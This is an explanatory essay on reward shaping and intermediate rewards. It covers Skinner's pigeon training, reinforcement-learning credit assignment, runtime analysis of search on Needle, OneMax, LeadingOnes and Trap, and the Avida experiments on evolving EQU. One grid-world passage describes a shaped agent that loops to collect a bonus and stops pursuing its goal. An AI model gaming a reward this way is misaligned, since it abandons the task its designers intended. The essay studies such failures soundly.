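# Reward shaping and intermediate-step rewards in evolution and reinforcement learning

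## What does it mean to reward an intermediate step?

Reward shaping means giving a learner extra rewards for progress towards a target behaviour, on top of the reward for the behaviour itself. The target behaviour is the complete behaviour that the trainer or designer wants, and the extra rewards are called intermediate rewards. Animal trainers use food as the reward, while engineers use numbers to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Something similar happens in evolution whenever a simpler version of a trait already helps the organisms that have it to reproduce.

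The classic case is a pigeon that has to learn to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer can wait for the bird to peck the spot by accident, which it may eventually do, and then feed it, which makes pecking more likely. The psychologist B. F. Skinner warned that the wait could last hours, days or weeks, and that some behaviours would never occur spontaneously. His procedure starts from something the bird already does. The trainer feeds it when it turns slightly towards the spot, from anywhere in the cage, and turning becomes more frequent. Then the trainer withholds food until the bird moves a little towards the spot, then until it stands closer, then until its head comes forward, and finally until its beak makes contact. A hungry bird that knows the food tray usually pecks the spot in two or three minutes. Skinner described this as reinforcing successive approximations, where reinforcing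 a behaviour means making it more frequent by following it with a reward.

The procedure works because the target behaviour differs only by degrees from things the bird already does. Skinner admitted one gap in the account, which is that the peck itself usually appears fully formed, either because a grown pigeon has long since learned to peck or because its species inherits the movement. The trainer only has to direct an existing peck to a new place. If pigeons didn't already peck, feeding them for leaning towards the wall might well teach them only to lean on it.

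### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that puts this arrangement into mathematics. A program, the agent, acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it observes a state (for the pigeon, where it stands and which way it faces), chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

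G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.005 when γ is 0.9. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected return.

The agent learns about its task only through that one number. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a paper on training mobile robots, points out that a single score for behaviour is much easier for a trainer to produce than the step-by-step error values that other kinds of machine learning require. In their university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) present the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If that is right, a designer who adds to the reward may also be changing the goal.

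The true reward is the one an agent gets for the target behaviour itself, before anyone adds to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, it is usually the win or loss in a game and the profit in finance. True rewards are often sparse, meaning that the agent receives them rarely, and in many tasks only on full success. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid, gets a positive reward for reaching the bottom right corner, and gets zero for every other move. A dense reward also distinguishes among incomplete attempts, as a reward that rose with every step nearer the corner would.

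When rewards are sparse, an agent must first succeed by chance. It must then work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a football player who receives credit or punishment only after a goal. Some of the passes and runs before the goal helped and others did not, but the same reward follows them all.

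Programs deal with this by bookkeeping. A common method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a corridor is ten moves long, with a reward only at the far end, and every estimate starts at zero. When the agent first reaches the end, only the estimate for the last move rises. If the agent walks straight each time, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises a little on the second pass, and the estimate for the first move doesn't change until the tenth pass, when it rises by a tiny amount. Refinements of the method spread credit faster, but the delay still slows learning. If every move earned a reward, all ten estimates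 would change on the first pass.

In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) bases his whole account on the delay between taking an action and being able to judge its true value. He calls this delay the reward horizon and argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening it. His experiments on a grid and a simulated two-legged walker support this, with learning getting faster as the horizon shrank.

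### Selection

Evolution by natural selection acts on a population whose members vary, pass their differences to their offspring, and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is the expected rate of reproduction, and small differences in it compound. A variant that starts as one individual in a thousand and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest will, luck aside, make up about a tenth of the population after fifty generations and over nine tenths after a hundred. Genetic algorithms, programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem, use the same process, except that the programmer writes the formula for fitness. The program scores each candidate, copies the high scorers with random changes, and discards the rest.

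Reward and fitness work in much the same way. Each makes whatever produced it more common, and neither requires the learner or organism to understand why it worked. Skinner drew this parallel: natural selection keeps or discards mutations according to their consequences, and reinforcement does the same with new forms of behaviour. Half of a useful behaviour therefore gains no advantage from what the other half will later make possible. It spreads reliably only if it brings a benefit now, which is why Darwin's account of complex organs relies on useful intermediate forms.

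Reinforcement learning changes one individual's policy through experience, while selection changes how many copies of an individual there are. A learner can receive a reward in the middle of an attempt, which lets it credit single actions, but selection acts on the whole organism. A helpful mutation and a harmful one in the same genome therefore become more or less common together until recombination separates them. An agent that tries a bad action loses some time, whereas a lineage that passes through a form that reproduces poorly may die out at that stage.

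Natural evolution has no designer, so it has no target behaviour and no true reward separate from fitness. When biologists speak of an intermediate reward in nature, they mean only that a simpler trait increased reproduction. The comparison with a trainer is exact in experiments where a researcher picks a target and decides what else will raise fitness along the way.

### Four practices with one name

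"Shaping" and "rewarding intermediate steps" can refer to at least four different practices, and a result about one may not hold for the others. The pigeon can illustrate all four.

Suppose the trainer gives the bird one grain whenever it faces the spot and ten whenever it pecks, and never changes these amounts. Facing the spot is then permanently rewarded as a small success in its own right. Evolution often rewards intermediate steps in this way, because a simple function that helps an organism reproduce can keep helping after a more complex one has appeared.

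One way to reward an intermediate step is to add a bonus to the true reward. This is usually written R′ = R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the extra reward for a given move from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Laud and DeJong, 2002) defines shaping in this sense, as an artificial increment, positive or negative, to the task's native rewards. A bird trained with grain cannot tell a bonus grain from any other, but the designer judges the finished policy by R alone and hopes that F has sped up the learning without changing the final policy.

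In Skinner's own method, the trainer rewards only behaviour that meets the current standard, and raises that standard in stages. A bird that got food for turning its head a minute ago now gets none for turning alone, so it soon has no reason to stop there. The pace of these increases matters. Skinner found that a trainer who rewards every tenth response, and later every fiftieth, can end up rewarding only every hundredth, although the animal would never have worked at that rate at the start. If rewards become too rare, it stops responding altogether. In machine learning, a designer can get a similar effect by ordering tasks from easy to hard. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) combines this ordering with a bonus. Its agent practises on a series of fairly easy tasks, learns from them to predict intermediate rewards, and uses those predictions on harder tasks.

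The remaining practice is to score the separate steps of a single attempt. A judge might watch one approach to the spot and mark each movement as good or bad, whether or not the approach ended in a peck. A mathematics teacher does this when marking a proof line by line, and so do researchers who train language models with "process rewards" for each step of reasoning rather than an "outcome reward" for the final answer. The judge, instead of the learning algorithm, then does the credit assignment, which helps only if the judge can recognise a good step.

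### From pigeons to robots

Harutyunyan and colleagues trace shaping back at least to Skinner's 1938 work, in which a rat learned to push a lever after being rewarded for any movement toward it. Skinner recalled being struck by a discovery in 1943, when he, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to swipe at a ball during a wartime project sponsored by the food company General Mills. The result "amazed us", he wrote in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), and Breland gave up academic psychology to train animals commercially.

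The term "shaping" reached robotics in the early 1990s. According to Lu and colleagues, Gullapalli and Barto used shaping in 1992 to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. In 1994 Mataric trained a group of mobile robots to forage. According to Laud, she rewarded several goals instead of one and added "progress estimators", signals of whether a robot was making progress toward its current goal.

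Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, working in Milan, took the idea furthest and named a book after it. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of the book, describes small wheeled robots that learned to follow a light, run home at a noise, or hunt for a light behind an obstacle. A separate reinforcement program supplied constant rewards and punishments. The robot's controller was a collection of if-then rules, each with a strength. A reward strengthened the rule behind the latest action, and part of the gain passed back to the rules that had triggered it, which is another way of assigning credit. A genetic algorithm then bred new rules from the strong ones, so the same machine used both reward and selection.

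Dorigo and Colombetti also trained in stages. For a robot that should chase lights but take shelter from noise, they advised training one module to chase and another to hide, then freezing both and training a coordinator to choose between them. Each module could ignore the signals that only the other needed, which left far fewer possible rules to search. *Robot shaping* (Dorigo and Colombetti, 1994) reports the best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. The evidence comes from demonstrations, and Shalizi remarks that their book has no quantitative explanation of why one regime works better than another. He says the hard part of the method is making sure that purely local decisions about what to reward add up to the right behaviour overall.

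In Skinner's version of shaping, the trainer stops rewarding each approximation once the bird is past it. When the term moved into software, designers of learning programs more often wrote a single bonus formula and left it in place. Laud and DeJong observed in 2002 that shaping rewards had until then been static. With a static bonus, the learner still receives the bonus for early progress each time it repeats that progress.

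On the grid, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse with time, because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning the bonus and stopped heading for the goal in the corner. At the discount factor they used, 0.99, moving right and left forever is worth about 50, while the forty moves to the goal are worth about 33 plus the discounted reward for the goal itself. When the experimenters converted the bonus into one based on a potential function (which assigns a number to each situation, with extra rewards calculated from the differences between those numbers), the agent learned faster than it did with no bonus at all.

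A rising standard can also teach the wrong behavior. Skinner described a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests and answers the louder ones. The child grows louder, and she gets used to it and then answers only still louder calls. She has taught her child to whine by following the pigeon procedure almost exactly.

Any reward for an intermediate step raises two questions. Does it help the learner reach a solution, and is that solution the right one?

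## Why can partial credit make a hopeless search feasible?

A lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations, and only one opens it. Someone who guesses at random and learns only whether the lock opened will need about 1.05 million guesses on average, because an event with probability p takes an average of 1/p tries. Never repeating a combination would roughly halve that number, but each extra switch would still double it. With 60 switches, a machine making a billion random guesses a second would need about 37 years on average.

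Now suppose the lock clicks when the first five switches are right, again when the next five are right, and so on. Five switches have only 32 settings, so each group takes about 32 random guesses and the whole lock about 128. Without the clicks, the searcher faces 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 possibilities, or about a million. Partial credit makes the search feasible mainly because the guesses for each group add up instead of multiplying. The benefit also depends on what earns the credit, and some rules make the search far slower than no partial credit at all.

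### Four ways to pay for the same combination

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have worked out these search times for a very simple algorithm. It starts from a random setting of the switches, flips one randomly chosen switch at a time, and keeps each change unless it lowers the reward. This amounts to natural selection with one parent and one offspring. The algorithm is usually called randomised local search, as in Doerr (2018), *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, though "climber" describes it better.

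If only the full combination earns a reward, the problem is called Needle, after the needle in a haystack. Climbing is useless here because every other setting earns zero. No flip lowers the reward, so the climber keeps every change and wanders at random. In *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, Doerr and Kelley (2024) derived an exact formula for the expected number of flips, which is about 1.11 million for 20 switches. That is slightly worse than guessing, because a random walk often returns to a setting it has just left.

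Next, let the pay equal the number of correct switches counted from the left, stopping at the first wrong one. This problem is LeadingOnes. Suppose the first six switches are right and the seventh is wrong:

- Flipping any of the first six lowers the pay, so the climber undoes it.
- Flipping anything to the right of the seventh leaves the pay unchanged, so the climber keeps the change without knowing whether it was a good one.
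- Flipping the seventh raises the pay. The climber picks that switch one time in 20, so the average wait is 20 flips.

By then the eighth switch is as likely to be right as wrong, because it started at random and the climber has flipped it without feedback since. Each switch therefore takes 20 flips with probability one half, or 10 on average, and all 20 take 200. For n switches, the same argument gives n × n × ½, or n²/2. Doerr proves that this is exact.

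A more generous rule, OneMax, pays for every correct switch wherever it stands. If the climber starts with all 20 wrong, its first flip is bound to raise the pay. After that 19 of the 20 switches are still wrong, so the next gain takes 20/19 flips on average, then 20/18, and so on until the last wrong switch, which takes 20. The total is

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 20 × 3.598 ≈ 72.

The sum in brackets is the twentieth harmonic number, H₂₀. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the same expression, nHₙ, for a collector who wants all n different coupons and receives one at random each time. Setting the last three switches takes over half of the 72 flips, because by then most flips hit a switch that is already right.

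The LeadingOnes figure of 200 flips assumed a random start, where about half the switches are already right. For OneMax from a random start, *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) gives nH₍ₙ/₂₎ − ½, or about 58 flips. With 1,000 switches, OneMax takes about 6,800 flips and LeadingOnes about 500,000. Both are easy for a computer, while random guessing would need a number of tries with 302 digits.

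In the final case, Trap, the climber receives one unit of reward for every *wrong* switch and 21 units for the full combination. The full combination still has the highest reward, but among all other settings, the reward rises with distance from it. The climber therefore keeps each flip that makes a correct switch wrong and undoes each flip that corrects one. After about 58 flips, it reaches the setting where all 20 switches are wrong, which earns 20 units. Any single flip from there lowers the reward to 19, so the climber stays there.

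The climber avoids getting stuck only if it starts on the target, or starts one switch away and flips that switch first. The chance of either is 2 in 1,048,576. Even if it restarted from a random setting each time it got stuck, it would need about 30 million flips on average to reach the target, nearly thirty times as many tries as random guessing.

Much of the theory concerns the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, a slightly freer searcher. It flips each switch independently with probability 1/n, so it changes one switch per trial on average but sometimes several, and it can't get stuck forever at any setting. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) collects the proven times for Needle, OneMax and Trap. The LeadingOnes figure appears in *Simple Hyper-heuristics Control the Neighbourhood Size of Randomised Local Search Optimally* (2018).

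| What earns pay | Test function | Climber, n switches | Climber, 20 switches | (1+1) evolutionary algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full combination | Needle | about 2ⁿ | 1.11 million | about 1.58 × 2ⁿ |
| Correct switches up to the first wrong one | LeadingOnes | n²/2 | 200 | about 0.86n² |
| Every correct switch | OneMax | about n ln n | 58 | about 2.72n ln n |
| Wrong switches, until all are correct | Trap | almost never succeeds | almost never succeeds | on the order of nⁿ |

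The last entry is by far the worst. From the all-wrong setting, the algorithm has to flip all 20 switches in one trial, and the chance of that is 1 in 20²⁰. This takes about 10²⁶ trials, or more than three billion years at a billion trials a second. On Needle, the same algorithm needs fewer than two million trials.

### Deception

Trap is an extreme case of deception, where rewarded partial progress leads away from the best solution. In *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, Liepins and Vose (1991) define deception using partial combinations, called schemata. A schema fixes some switches and leaves the rest open, for example "switch 3 up, switch 8 down, anything elsewhere". Its utility is the average reward over all the combinations that fit it. Two schemata compete if they fix the same switches in different positions. Utility matters because a genetic algorithm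 tends to make more copies of a schema whose utility is above average.

A problem is deceptive of order m if some combination other than the target wins every such competition between schemata that fix at most m switches. It is fully deceptive if the exact opposite of the target wins every competition except the one in which the schemata fix all the switches.

Trap passes this test. If one switch is fixed in the wrong position, the other 19 contribute 9.5 on average, for a total of 10.5. If it is fixed in the right position, the average is just over 9.5, because the 21 units for the full combination are spread over half a million settings. Even with 19 switches fixed, the average is 19.5 if all 19 are wrong and only 11 if all 19 are right.

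Needle isn't deceptive by this definition. If the full combination scores 1, combinations with a given switch set correctly average 1/524,288 and those with it set wrongly average zero, so every comparison favours the target. But the searcher can't measure that difference until it has found the combination. Without that information, the search takes about a million tries on this lock, and misleading information can make it take far more.

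Deception also depends on what counts as a small change. Liepins and Vose had earlier constructed a fully deceptive function of any length above two, with much the same shape as Trap. They show that a different encoding makes it fully easy. In the new encoding, one switch flips all the old switches, and each of the others flips all but one. Flipping a single new switch then takes the search from the all-wrong setting to the target. So if partial credit misleads a search, a designer might change the moves available to it instead of the rewards.

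### From switches to sequences of actions

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning whenever success takes a long sequence of correct actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes sparse and delayed rewards as still among the field's central obstacles.

The lock can be replaced with a chain of 20 states, in each of which the agent can take one of two actions. The right action moves it to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The only reward lies beyond the twentieth state. An agent that acts at random succeeds on one attempt in 2²⁰. Half its attempts end after one action, a quarter after two, and so on, so an attempt lasts about two actions on average, and the first reward takes an average of about 2.1 million actions. If the agent's estimates of return start at zero, they all stay at zero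 until it reaches that reward.

Now suppose each right action is rewarded, and the agent repeats actions that were rewarded and avoids those that weren't. It will guess wrong in about half the states. A mistake in the k-th state wastes an attempt of k actions, so the mistakes use up (1 + 2 + … + 20)/2 = 105 actions on average. The successful run adds 20, for a total of 125.

Laud and DeJong (2003) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks that always begin in the same state and last a limited number of actions. The critical region is the set of states that the optimal policy can visit, which may be one corridor of a huge maze. The reward horizon is H if, from any state in that region, looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best next action.

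That requires two things. The plan that earns the most over those H steps must begin with the action that is best for the whole task, and its lead over every rival plan must be large enough, compared with chance variation, for the agent to notice it. For the second condition, they require that the sum of the two plans' variances, divided by the difference between their average returns, stay below a fixed limit.

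When the chain has a single reward at the end, the horizon is 20. From the first state, there are 2²⁰ plans, and none looks better than any other until one reaches the end. A reward at every fifth state cuts the horizon to 5, which leaves at most 32 plans to compare at each state. A reward for every right action cuts it to 1, which leaves two actions to compare. Grading each step of a language model's reasoning is an attempt to shorten the horizon in the same way.

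Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries every plan of length H from an unfamiliar state, enough times to identify the best one. It then commits to the first action of that plan and moves on to the states beyond. Laud and DeJong prove that the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, but does not depend on the total number of states.

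The proof assumes that the agent knows H in advance. The definition also requires that rewards within the horizon point towards the right action, so even frequent misleading rewards don't shorten the horizon. The theorem explains well why shaping speeds up learning when it works, but a designer can't use it to tell whether a proposed reward will work.

Laud and DeJong also tested the idea on a standard learning program, which had to make a simulated two-legged machine walk as far as it could in about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that had already worked well and delivered its average after every action, every five actions or every fifteen. The program first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 with no shaping. Learning slowed as the horizon grew, as the theory predicts, but far less than exponentially: a horizon fifteen times as long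 made it about three times slower. The exponential bound applies to an algorithm that compares every plan, and a walker that has learned to take one step already earns some reward for distance. The experiment also covers only one task and one shaping reward, and Laud and DeJong infer that the reward was accurate from the fact that it worked.

In later work on the same idea, Littman (2022) proposes choosing rewards that make the best action stand out clearly from the others and that require as little looking ahead as possible.

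### Ruling out parts of the search

A good objection to the chain example is that the agent doesn't need the extra rewards. An agent that remembered which actions it had tried, and went to the states it had visited least, would learn that one action in each state sends it back to the start. It would get through the chain in about the same 125 actions. The figure of 2.1 million is for random exploration, and researchers have long known better ways to explore.

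Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners mostly design rewards by hand, even though the best general exploration methods need a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Their explanation is that a general method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. This hardly matters for the chain, which has 20 states, but the lock has over a million, so an explorer that seeks out new settings still has to try nearly all of them.

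What a shaped reward can add, on their account, is permission to ignore most of the states. They suppose that the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of how much reward the best policy would still collect from each state s. The true value V*(s) may be higher than the estimate, but at most by a factor β:

V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s.

They build this into an existing algorithm that keeps deliberately optimistic estimates and gives a bonus to rarely tried actions. Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ, so it explores unpromising states less, and caps each state's estimate at βṼ.

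Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 9, and the designer's estimate for the left-hand passage is 4. If β is 1.5, the passage can be worth at most 1.5 times the estimate, or 6, so the learner drops it after a limited number of visits, along with every state that can be reached only through it. If β is 3, the passage could be worth up to 12, and the learner can't use the estimate to rule it out.

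Gupta and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the total reward the learner misses by not starting with the best policy. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the number of states that remain after such pruning, rather than of the number in the whole task. Besides the condition on Ṽ, the proof assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the learner knows the reward function, and that states reached at different time steps count as different.

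They tested the method on small mazes. It helped most in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies at one end, because the estimate rules out the other half. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration goes the same way anyway. Values of β up to 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. They made each estimate by randomly distorting the true values, so the tests show how much a good estimate helps but reveal little about how to get one. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual practice of adding a bonus to the reward, because this method uses the estimate only to steer exploration and limit optimism.

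### What the speed-up depends on

The first requirement for partial credit to work is that the learner can reach the next rewarded step by chance in a reasonable time. In the lock example, the search takes about 128 guesses with a click for every five correct switches and about 2,048 with a click for every ten. The Royal Road functions are similar because they also reward whole blocks.

The learner also has to be able to detect the gain. LeadingOnes takes more than three times as long as OneMax on 20 switches because correct switches beyond the first wrong one add no reward, so the climber may flip them back without lowering the reward. Errors in reading the reward also hide progress. Doerr proves that if a correct switch never lowers the true reward, the climber's expected time grows at most exponentially with n, even when most readings are wrong. In the worst case, very noisy partial credit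 may help no more than having none, but it can't slow the climber as badly as Trap does.

Partial credit helps only if the search keeps its gains. If a hill climber kept every flip regardless of its effect on the reward, it would need the same 1.11 million flips on OneMax as on Needle. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer, whose 1999 analysis was the first to give a precise time for Needle, described the problem as optimisation without selection. On the chain, the agent loses its position after every mistake, but this does little harm as long as it remembers which actions were right.

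The rewarded steps must also lie on a route to the target, which is the hardest condition to check in advance. Rewarding each correct switch requires already knowing the combination. In most real tasks nobody does, so the designer has to guess what progress looks like. Under Gupta and colleagues' condition, if the estimate is far too low near the target, only a very large β satisfies the inequality, and then the estimate rules out almost nothing. A plain bonus has no such safeguard. If a robot gets more reward the closer it is to a goal on the other side of a wall, and the only door is behind the robot, it will stay pressed against the wall, stuck like the climber on Trap.

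## What happened when digital organisms were paid for simpler functions?

Charles Darwin faced the same difficulty with organs such as the eye, whose many interdependent parts are very unlikely to have appeared all at once by accident. He proposed that complex organs evolved through many small changes, that each intermediate form was useful to the animal that had it, and that an organ sometimes changed its function along the way. If he was right, the evolution of complex organs involves intermediate rewards that nobody designed.

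Biologists can seldom check this account from beginning to end because most intermediate forms are extinct, the fossil record has gaps, and researchers only partly understand how genes build a complex organ. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, instead studied computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They could save every ancestor of every program and choose which intermediate steps to reward.

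### How Avida works

The experiment used Avida, software that maintains a population of small self-copying programs called digital organisms. An organism's genome is a circular list of instructions, drawn from 26 possible ones, that a simulated processor executes in order. The ancestor of every population had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled the copying and the other 35 were repeats of an instruction that did nothing.

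Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of turning into a different one, and each new genome had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. The ancestor therefore averaged 0.225 mutations per copy.

The organisms lived on a grid with 3,600 places. A new organism took over either its parent's place or one of the eight around it, and the previous occupant died. Organisms that copied themselves quickly therefore tended to replace slower ones. An organism's copying speed depended on how much processor time it received and how much it needed to make a copy.

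Every organism received processor time in proportion to the length of its genome, and it could earn more by performing logic functions, which combine two 32-bit numbers bit by bit. With four bits instead of 32, the inputs might be 1100 and 1010. The function NAND ("not and") gives 0 where both inputs have a 1, and gives 1 everywhere else, so its output is 0111. The function EQU ("equals") gives 1 wherever the inputs agree, so its output is 1001.

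Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs any logic. An organism has to build every other function by applying nand several times, storing the results and feeding them back in. EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. One way to do it is:

1. Apply nand to A and B.
2. Apply nand to A and the result of step 1.
3. Apply nand to B and the result of step 1.
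4. Apply nand to the results of steps 2 and 3. This gives XOR, which is 1 wherever the inputs differ.
5. Apply nand to the XOR result and itself, which flips every bit and gives EQU.

An organism that already computes XOR this way needs one more nand operation to compute EQU, plus instructions to move numbers around and output the answer. Lenski and colleagues set the reward for each function at 2ⁿ, where n is the fewest nand operations that can produce it.

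| Functions | Minimum nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism earned each reward at most once in its lifetime, and only if all 32 bits of the answer were right. An organism that got 31 bits of EQU right earned nothing for it, so the only intermediate rewards were for performing simpler functions correctly. The rewards were multiplied together, so an organism that performed both NAND and AND received eight times the basic amount of processor time.

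### The EQU experiment

The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and there are about 8 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of that length. Many different programs perform EQU, so the odds of finding one by chance are better than 1 in 8 × 10²⁶. But a run lasted almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, and in that time the whole population tested only some tens of millions of genomes.

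When all nine functions paid, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions. There are eight ways to leave out one function and 28 ways to leave out two, so they ran ten populations in each of 36 environments. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when all eight were rewarded. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments.

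Finally, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none of the 50 populations evolved it. If the other rewards made no difference, a contrast this large with the first 50 populations would occur by chance less than once in 200 million times. The EQU-only populations failed even though they tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. They tested more because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster.

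With zero successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the result doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without rewards for simpler functions. The experiment also didn't test removing more than two but fewer than all eight of those rewards, so it doesn't show how many simpler functions must be rewarded.

The simpler functions appear even without rewards. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran 20 Avida populations in which no function was rewarded. All nine functions except XOR and EQU still appeared by mutation in most runs, but they stayed rare. NOT, the most common, never reached more than 134 organisms in a population of up to 3,600. AND-NOT appeared in all 20 populations, but its peak averaged 11 organisms.

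So a reward does less to make a simple function appear than to spread and preserve it. The next useful mutation has far more chances to occur in an organism that performs the function when 3,000 organisms perform it than when 11 do for a few generations. In the 20-switch lock analogy, the populations not rewarded for simple functions kept finding correct groups of switches and losing them.

### One lineage, step by step

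Avida can record every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful population's winning lineage from the ancestor to the end of the run. They counted a step each time an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The lineage had 344 such steps over many thousands of generations, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the helpful steps gave the organism a function that its parent had not performed, and in six of these it also lost a simpler one.

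The first organism that could perform EQU had 60 instructions. To find out which ones EQU depended on, the researchers replaced each in turn with an instruction that did nothing. EQU failed in 35 cases, and 22 of those instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 were inherited unchanged from the ancestor. The other 27 arose by mutation, 26 of them before any organism in the line could perform EQU. Most of the instructions had been selected because they were useful for something else, and the last mutation combined them to produce EQU.

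Later work also found that Avida's functions share a lot of code. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski and colleagues (2015) started populations from an organism that already performed AND and EQU, then selected for EQU and against AND. Only 47 of 100 populations lost AND. When they did the same with OR in place of AND, all 100 lost OR. A simpler function can therefore be hard to remove while the complex one is still selected for, but this depends on the function.

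The strangest step in the lineage was step 110, when a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had that genome. At step 111, one of them produced an offspring with a mutation that created EQU and destroyed AND. Counting only the rewards in the table, losing NAND halved the lineage's processor time, gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, and losing AND divided it by 4, which left the lineage with four times as much processor time as at step 109.

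When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost that ability. EQU therefore depended on the mutation that had removed NAND. This ruled out what population geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a harmful mutation spreads only because it happens to be in the same genome as a beneficial one. Hitchhiking also affects genetic algorithms.

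They repeated the test in the other populations. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the step just before EQU appeared was harmful, and in three of those five, undoing that step destroyed EQU. A climber that rejects every harmful change, like the one in the switch examples, could not have taken those three paths.

### How much do harmful steps matter?

Three cases could be unusual, so Covert, Lenski and colleagues compared normal populations with populations in which harmful mutations could not occur (*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, 2013).

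Covert's doctoral thesis, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), had already described a way to remove harmful mutations from populations of digital organisms. All nine functions were rewarded on the same scale as in the 2003 experiment. Whenever an organism divided, the software checked whether the offspring's mutation was harmful. In some populations it undid harmful mutations, which also lowered the total number of mutations. In others it kept drawing new mutations until it found one that was not merely harmful, which kept the total up. Each treatment had 50 populations. Under both treatments, the populations without harmful mutations ended with lower fitness than the normal ones.

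This is surprising, because a population that never makes harmful copying errors should lose fewer offspring. Covert and colleagues attribute it to fitness valleys, where an improvement needs two mutations and the first is harmful by itself. A population without harmful mutations can't cross them. Raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or removed the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. The benefit persisted when organisms could exchange parts of their genomes, which answers a doubt that Lenski and colleagues had raised about their own asexual organisms.

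Most harmful mutations stay harmful, however. In his summary of the 2013 study, Covert reports that 50 populations over 45,000 generations contained only 36 harmful mutations that became part of a larger gain after a later mutation. Only 11 of those were necessary for the population's further progress. The finding is a reason to let some organisms that do slightly worse than their parents survive, but not to reward harmful mutations.

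One lineage in Covert's thesis shows why a drop in fitness can be necessary. A mutation carried by over 10,000 organisms made them copy themselves a little faster, but it also made it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to evolve EQU, a function worth a factor of 32 in fitness. The mutation that followed was harmful because it undid this small gain, but it reopened the way to EQU.

Harmful mutations were also useful in a model without logic functions. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated evolving RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially helpful ones without slowing progress. This was partly because many of the harmful mutations had become advantageous by the time they spread through the population.

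### What "no particular intermediate stage was essential" means

Lenski and colleagues conclude that no particular intermediate stage was essential for evolving complex functions. They found that EQU can still evolve when any one simpler function, or any pair, goes unrewarded, because other functions supply the parts. But the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU show that some intermediate rewards were necessary.

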